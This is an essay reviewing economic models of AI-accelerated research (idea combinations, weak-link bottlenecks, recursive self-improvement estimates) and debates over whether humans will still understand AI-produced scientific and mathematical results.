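Researchers can get more from their effort by making better choices about what to try. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats discovery as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Ten ideas can form 2^10, or 1,024, combinations (counting single ideas and the empty set), and 20 ideas can form more than a million. Most combinations are worthless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones.

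In the model, the burden of knowledge limits how many ideas each researcher can use. If there are A ideas in the world, each researcher can use A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 (10 percent) but only 20 out of 400 (5 percent).

AI can help in two ways, which have different long-run effects. A search tool that finds relevant papers raises φ, which permanently raises the growth rate. For example, if the population grows by 1 percent a year and there is no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. A tool that predicts which combinations will work, such as a program that screens possible drug molecules, speeds up growth only for a while, though technology ends up at a higher level.

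The second result comes from Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any prediction tool. If a tool kept even a small part of its advantage forever, growth in the model would eventually speed up without limit. They say they prefer to avoid that outcome because it would break any reasonable growth model. This is a sensible reason for an economist to choose the assumption, but it is not evidence that prediction tools will stop helping.

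*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, a later paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models the case in which testing is expensive. A predictive model ranks the candidates, and researchers test the most promising first. If one of 1,000 molecules works, finding it by testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average. If the ranking reliably puts that molecule somewhere in the top 50, finding it takes about 25. AI can therefore reduce the cost of discovery even if each laboratory test takes as long as before.

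Better guidance could also make researchers less adventurous. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), researchers choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Beyond a certain level of automation, they choose ideas closer together, and further use of AI slows the growth of knowledge. The simulation relies on assumed formulas, so it shows that this could happen but not how likely it is.

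In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into four stages, which are choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of these stages. Oettl writes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that AI has transformed the design stage of drug discovery, and that the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials, which take more than ten years. Software can move faster because its testing is digital too.

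Multiplying the productivities of the stages together understates the effect of bottlenecks. If design became 1,000 times more productive and nothing else changed, the product would rise 1,000-fold, even if every design still had to wait for the same trials. Other economists use equations in which a gain at one stage cannot make up for a slow stage elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend more on steps that are "essential and yet hard to improve", called weak links, than on what people do well.

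Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines make 90 of those days' work 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days remain. The project takes 10.9 days, so it is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the ten days, so the project can never become more than ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law from computer science:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

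Here p is the share of research time spent on steps that machines speed up, and s is how many times faster they make those steps. With p at 90 percent, raising s from 100 to a million increases the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to just under 10. Raising p to 99 percent, with s still at 100, increases it to 50. Beyond a certain point, having machines take over another step helps far more than making them faster at the steps they already do.

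The limit of 10 assumes that nobody moves to the remaining work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) lets a laboratory spend its whole budget wherever it helps most, and the limit in his example is 225. Machines initially account for a third of the budget and people for two thirds. AI then becomes infinitely productive at the machines' tasks and at 90 percent of the people's. The remaining human tasks initially used a fifteenth of the budget (10 percent of two thirds).

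In this version of the model, a task's share of the budget equals its share of the delay. Removing all the other tasks therefore makes research 15 times faster. The laboratory can also spend 15 times as much on the tasks that remain, which makes them 15 times faster again, so research becomes 225 (15 × 15) times faster overall.

Which estimate is better depends on what work remains. A laboratory with 15 times as many people could inspect 15 times as many cell cultures, but it could not finish a two-year clinical trial in seven weeks. Amdahl's limit is more realistic where researchers mostly have to wait.

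The limit is also much lower if AI takes over fewer tasks. In Jones's model, automating 25 percent of human tasks makes research at most four times faster. If AI takes over no human tasks, research becomes at most 2.25 times faster, even if AI is infinitely good at the tasks machines already do. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

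These figures depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones relies on estimates of their strength in hundreds of fields, from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. In the median field, bottlenecks were about as strong as in Amdahl's law. But the study compared teams of people with different abilities, and machines might work together differently.

AlphaFold provides a more direct test because it made one step in biology far faster. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent compared with proteins whose structure was already known. They found no sign so far that early drug development had turned to these proteins. This is consistent with other steps limiting drug discovery, although drug developers may just need more time.

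### A slow explosion

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. Every task in their model is essential, and the scarcest task limits total output. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the US economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth.

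Their full model also includes a feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, so ideas quickly get harder to find. If machines improve as fast as they have in US business generally, growth rises gradually, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

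The equations no longer describe a real economy when they produce infinite income, but the simulation shows that even very fast automation could take decades to have its full effect. The numbers are preliminary and based partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in the past. The model implies that machines in US business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

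*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' growth forecasts to this view of bottlenecks. The optimists reply that machines may remove the weak links too. In the 100-day project, halving the ten days of human work would at first have saved only 5 percent of the time. Once machines have sped up the other 90 days, it saves 46 percent of what remains, so there is much more reason to put people and machines to work on it.

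This is a good objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so research cannot be aimed at whichever task is holding up the others. But a strong incentive does not guarantee a solution. Drug companies have long had good reasons to shorten clinical trials, and trials still take years. Automation can also create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

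### Estimates for AI research

The feedback loop could be strongest in AI research, where machines would improve themselves. Several economists have tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents came out, and they think it has been rising.

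Tadepalli argues that the standard equation treats researchers as too interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. His own model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
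- *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns to research on both AI capability and efficiency are above 1, meaning that each doubling of accumulated research yields more than enough improvement to produce the next. Both are needed because people remain the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while greater capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks unless efficiency rises too. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations.

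The capability estimate may be too high for open-ended research, because it relies on METR's tasks, which have well-defined outcomes. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of the calculation they easily can, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of leading experiments, they hardly can.

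### Measurements that could decide between the models

Comparing fields could help distinguish the burden of knowledge from fishing out. If the burden is the main problem, AI should reduce the cost of discovery most in fields where newcomers have the most to learn, which Benjamin Jones's citation trees roughly measure. If fishing out is the main problem, how much newcomers have to learn should make little difference to how much AI reduces the cost.

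Researchers could test for weak links by tracking how laboratories spend their time and money. If bottlenecks are strong, the share spent on tasks that people still do should grow as machines get faster at a fixed set of tasks. If that share falls, either the bottlenecks are weaker than economists think or machines are taking over more tasks, so researchers would also need to record which tasks people still do.

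Jones suggests listing the tasks in each field, comparing the cost of people and AI for each task, and then varying the inputs in experiments to see how much the result changes. For example, an AI company could randomly give some teams more computing power and others more staff. This would be a better way to resolve the disagreement about computing power than fitting equations to past spending. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration in AI research can sustain itself, more than all his other inputs combined.

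Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* makes predictions about team size that outsiders can test. In its model, a leader supplies judgement and the other members carry out tasks. AI at first makes teams larger, because cheaper work lets the leader take on more of it. Teams shrink only once AI does nearly all the tasks that do not need a person. The central estimate for this threshold is 91 percent in a field where AI could eventually do every task except the leader's. Fourie predicts that teams will shrink first in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, around 2028 if AI spreads widely enough.

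Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers in many fields and found no detectable effect on team size up to the end of 2025. According to Contaldi's figures, the average number of authors on mathematics papers fell in 2026, earlier than Fourie's central forecast. But those figures cover everyone who posts a paper, so the fall could come from newcomers writing alone while established teams stay the same size.

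## Whether people will still understand the results

Economic models of research count new ideas whether or not anyone understands them. AI systems could therefore make science more productive by this measure while people understand less and less of it.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined where that might lead in a one-page story for *Nature*, written as an editorial in a journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. In the story, gene therapy before birth has given some people, the "metahumans", far more powerful brains, and they now dominate research. They exchange findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human journals can print only translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

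The human scientists who stay in the field interpret metahuman work. Some decipher the translated papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. One group uses a neutrino detector to study a distant particle collider. Metahumans designed both machines, and nobody knows how either works. Critics in the story compare this work to studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are readily available. According to the editorial, however, interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and people may notice uses that metahumans overlook.

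The barrier in the story is biological, because the link works only in brains altered before they develop. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing and respond in human language, so they already share a language with people. If their discoveries become incomprehensible, the cause will have to lie in the discoveries or the explanations.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) starts with a simpler case, an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives its reasons. Its answer might be a vaccine, a protein structure or a proof that a machine can check. People would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should, but nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on the work if the oracle disappeared. The example assumes that discovering and checking answers takes no time, money or effort, so anything that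 still seems to be missing must be something else.

### Knowing that and knowing why

On their account, understanding is missing. A person can know from a reliable source that a theorem is true, but to understand it, they must grasp for themselves why it is true.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a way to recognise this grasp in 2005. They held that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation, as *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* explains (Krenn and Champion, 2026). For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can tell that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only run a simulation gets the right pressure but has to run it again for every new case.

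Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities:

- *Comprehension*: people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits.
- *Critical assessment*: they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- *Capability retention*: they keep the skills to do the work without depending on a particular AI system.

These abilities belong to the scientific community as a whole. No single scientist has to understand everything, but people must hold that understanding collectively and pass it on to newcomers. Otherwise a field could have an archive of correct results that nobody can use critically.

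Mathematics already has results that are known but poorly understood. After Lean confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard still said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

### Two tests for handing research to AI

Heidari and Mohseni argue that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding in the service of human ends. They deliberately assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument does not expire as the models improve. From this principle they derive two tests:

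- *Human understanding*: scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so.
- *Human direction*: accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

They value understanding for its own sake, because it helps people notice and correct failures, and because it lets a society decide together what to do. The second reason has the widest appeal, but it depends on AI systems sometimes being wrong or pursuing aims that people do not share. The two researchers concede that it would matter less if people could verify that AI was aligned with human aims. The other two reasons would remain, though a critic may weigh the values behind them differently.

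The tests give different answers for different tasks. In a systematic review, most of the understanding comes from combining the findings, so AI can search for and screen papers. In ethnography, the researcher learns through a relationship with the people being studied, and replacing the researcher with AI would change the study. AI can do much of the work of checking whether results reproduce, provided the researchers understand what it is checking. A named person should make the final judgement about what the results mean.

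One proposal is for newcomers to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well, and were worse at finding errors, than people who learned it without AI. They also did not save a significant amount of time.

Nobody can see whether a researcher interpreted the data before or after asking a model. The proposal therefore relies on examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, in which researchers have to defend their work without AI. This is more practical than a ban, but it takes time from experts who already have too much to review.

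One difficulty with the direction test is that an AI system that knew exactly what people value might choose better questions than funders do. Heidari and Mohseni answer that predicting an election with certainty would not make the vote unnecessary, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. The comparison fits broad priorities, such as how much to spend on cancer research, better than it fits a choice among a thousand drug candidates, which depends largely on which drug is likely to work. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate many routine choices, so how much people could delegate depends largely on which choices count as routine.

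### The cost of waiting for an explanation

If AI could cure a disease years sooner, keeping research in human hands would mean more people die of it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their principle restricts what scientists may record as understood, but not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. A treatment discovered by an AI system could likewise go into use after successful trials, labelled as verified but not yet understood.

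They also allow scientists to skip the work of understanding during the research in an emergency. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and the researchers must disclose what they have done. The results then get priority for later explanation. However, a democratic decision could be slow, and this exception is meant for emergencies.

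These replies answer most of the objection, but, as Heidari and Mohseni admit, explaining a treatment that already works still takes money that could be spent on finding another one.

Their paper also draws on *After Science* (2025), an essay by Evans and Duede, who observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. Control without understanding can be well worth having, as anaesthesia shows, but it is less dependable when conditions change. When a patient differs from everyone in a drug's trial, a doctor who knows only that the drug worked there has little basis for predicting its effect. Knowing the mechanism would at least allow the doctor to make an informed guess.

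### Relying on experts and relying on machines

Scientists already depend on knowledge they do not have themselves. A biologist, for example, may trust a statistician's analysis without being able to reproduce it. The philosopher Ortmann has argued that relying on AI is no different in principle and requires only that the system be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni disagree because the statistician understands the analysis, and colleagues can question the statistician and hold them responsible. If an AI system produces a result that nobody understands, scientists have no such person to turn to.

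This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on the oracle, which gives no reasons. It is weaker when an AI system can answer detailed questions about its result, since people could then question it much as they would a colleague. The system would still differ from a colleague in responsibility, because it has no reputation to lose. People can hold its developers to account, but the developers may not understand the result either.

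Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out counting AI systems as members of the scientific community, which would make whatever those systems understood part of what science understands. But they argue that science serves human ends, and that understanding held only by machines does not help people judge what they are acting on. This partly restates their principle, and it will not persuade someone who thinks science succeeds when any mind understands the world. Their more practical point is that people who depend on AI systems for every check cannot independently confirm that those systems are reliable.

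The hardest objection to answer is that scientists have always given up some understanding of their work. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually had that understanding instead. Earlier tools also automated one step and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can do both. Even in the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, people designed the strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases.

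AI breaks with this history more in some results than in others. Alpöge supplied part of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a person understood at least some of the strategy from the start. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres. Those results may have involved no human strategy to pass on.

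### Believing that one understands

People can also lose understanding without noticing. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three mistaken beliefs that AI tools could encourage:

- *Illusion of explanatory depth*: a scientist believes that he or she understands something more deeply than is the case.
- *Illusion of exploratory breadth*: scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but consider only those that AI tools can test.
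- *Illusion of objectivity*: they think a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

The illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, has the most direct experimental support. In one study, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better too, although they had no basis for saying so. Other studies found that people mistook information they could look up online for their own knowledge, and that students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI help.

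Online volunteers and students may be easier to mislead than scientists working in their own field. But Messeri and Crockett also cite research in which scientists overestimated their understanding of science, and they expect the danger to be greater when researchers use AI outside their field. A common error is to treat an accurate prediction as an explanation. For example, a program might predict from X-rays which patients have pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital took the picture. A researcher who sees only its accuracy might conclude that it has found a sign of the disease.

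The other two illusions were mostly predictions about what would happen if AI tools spread. The later finding that AI papers cluster around fewer topics is consistent with a loss of breadth. But the illusion also requires that the researchers be unaware of the narrowing, which the finding does not show.

Illusions of understanding would also make the labels that Heidari and Mohseni propose less reliable. A researcher who wrongly believes they understand a result will label it "understood". Having other experts question researchers is therefore a better safeguard than asking researchers to label their own results.

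### What mathematicians produce

Mathematicians have argued about this for decades, because their field can so clearly separate whether a result is correct from whether people understand it. Thurston held that mathematicians' real product is human understanding and that theorems are a means to it. He gave the example of the derivative, which one can think of as the slope of a line touching a curve, as a speed, or as how a graph looks under ever greater magnification. A formal definition is enough for a logical proof, but Thurston remembered absorbing each of these ideas separately and working hard to reconcile them.

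*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. The article criticised speculative mathematics and cited Thurston's own work as a great insight without a fully published proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They were arguing about ideas that had not yet been fully proved, whereas with some AI results mathematicians now have a proof and are looking for the ideas behind it.

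The mathematician David Bessis, who left academia to found a machine learning company, thinks his profession has rewarded the wrong part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) contrasts "official math", the system of axioms and theorems, with "secret math", the intuition people use to extend it. The theorem he ranks as his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. He never submitted the paper containing the theorem to a journal. He then used one of the paper's definitions to solve a classical problem, which permanently raised his standing among mathematicians.

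Mathematics gives its best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems, and it will need another way to choose if machines can easily supply proofs. This argument does not show that definitions are safe from automation. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) accepts that machines can propose definitions but says people will still decide which ones to teach and build on.

Srivastava also gives an example of how long understanding can take. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed algebraic systems in which one copy of the system has the same structure as several copies put together, as if a line had the same structure as a plane. These systems seemed an oddity until about forty years later, when mathematicians recognised them as the simplest members of a large family, each built from a diagram of points and arrows. They could then use the diagram to read off properties that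 had seemed hard to control. Confirming Leavitt's theorem did not require this later understanding.

### The case for AI as a teacher

AI systems may also become good at explaining results. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), asks why anyone should assume that AI will excel at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay also reports Scott Armstrong's view, shared with Timothy Gowers, that only the order has changed. People used to understand the ideas before they had a proof, and now they may need some weeks to understand a proof they already have.

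Some evidence supports this optimism. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cites First Proof, an independent project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Experts graded the answers for exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems wrote the explanations themselves, although the problems were ones people could understand, since the contributors already knew the solutions.

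First proofs are also often much harder to understand than they need to be. The Riemann proof, for example, became far shorter within days. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages. King describes how Noga Alon, Gowers and others checked and simplified another AI proof of a long-open problem and placed it in context.

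Researchers can also design a discovery system so that its results are easier to understand. Mario Krenn's group uses AI to design physics experiments, and in earlier work the researchers usually needed weeks to understand why a new design worked. They then built Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a simple graph and removes every unnecessary part. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand its designs immediately. In one case, the researchers recognised the structure behind a solution and extended it to more complex systems, which is the kind of understanding de Regt describes.

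They propose going further with a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, draw diagrams, answer questions and set exercises to test what a person had learned. It could raise comprehension above its present level, since most people already take nearly all of science on trust. It would also reduce the cost of training. In tests, readers have already benefited from simplified scientific text.

#### What a teacher would have to get right

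Current models do not always explain proofs well. Tao shares Idrissi's complaint that they bury the important steps, and he warns that a proof can also be too polished to show which parts were difficult. In human writing, readers can often tell from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. An AI teacher could deliberately mark the difficult steps, but today's models give little information about how they found a proof.

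Readers must also do some of the work themselves. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, drawing on a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays the mathematicians' complaint that AI can do the homework they would have learned from. The programming experiment supports this concern, although its participants had help with a task rather than a system designed to teach them. A good teaching system might leave students to do the exercises.

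The best reason for optimism is that nobody has shown a general obstacle to explanation. But explanations may not arrive whenever proofs do, because companies have strong incentives to announce famous results and weaker ones to spend months making them teachable. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student at Bonn, proposes redefining mathematicians as people who work on human understanding and changing how they earn credit to match.

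### Unexplained or impossible to explain

A result that nobody has explained yet may become clear within weeks, or it may be beyond what any person can grasp, and the two cases look the same at first.

Krenn and two colleagues also used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. The system found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones that hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. People can calculate how the designs perform, but Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis, the researchers still did not understand the overall idea that made them work.

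Half a year is a short time to conclude that something is impossible to understand. Leavitt's systems took decades to understand, even though people had invented them. Failure to explain a result proves only that the people who tried have not managed it. People have not yet managed to explain the Riemann proof. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas, which implies that he thinks people will eventually do so.

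The strange style of AI proofs is weak evidence that people will be unable to understand AI's results. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements*. Separate AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another in the results they cited as to the human proofs. This pattern held across models, so the difference seems to be systematic. But people have understood Euclid's theorems for more than two thousand years, and an unfamiliar proof does not put those theorems beyond human understanding.

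The better reasons to expect that people will be unable to understand some results are theoretical. Krenn and Champion point out that people look for simple models partly because they have limited memory and calculate slowly. A machine without those limits could use a theory too large for anyone to hold in mind. Such a theory might have no simple version, and then a teacher could explain parts of it but not how the whole works.

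Some short theorems also have no short proof. If we could calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for the usual axioms of mathematics, so no such limit can be calculated, and some provable statements need proofs far too long for anyone to read.

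Length alone does not prevent understanding, since a person can follow the overall argument of the four-colour proof without reading every case. Nobody knows how many important theorems lack even an outline that people can follow. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) asks whether machine discoveries will keep arriving in concepts that people can easily understand, and no published result yet settles the question. It would be a bad sign if explanations took longer and longer even with AI help, or if people could use the results but never extend them to a new case without a machine.

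Physicists faced with long machine proofs have suggested working through them in parts before anyone understands the whole. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) recommends isolating manageable pieces of an argument and deriving them again by familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI. If this works, some people may go on to find simpler proofs. Otherwise, researchers will at least know which part they can't explain.

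Science could also become harder to understand even if every result has an explanation that people could follow. Tao describes five stages in solving a mathematical problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working the result into the textbooks with the "right proof rather than its first proof". AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable but expects it to benefit least, because it requires broad agreement among people.

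Suppose machines produce 100 verified results a year and people come to understand 30 of them. After ten years, people would still not understand 700 results, even though a few months of study might have been enough for any one of them. Better teaching would help people understand more results each year, but faster discovery could still widen the gap. Heidari and Mohseni therefore recommend that researchers first explain the findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and those on which many other findings depend.
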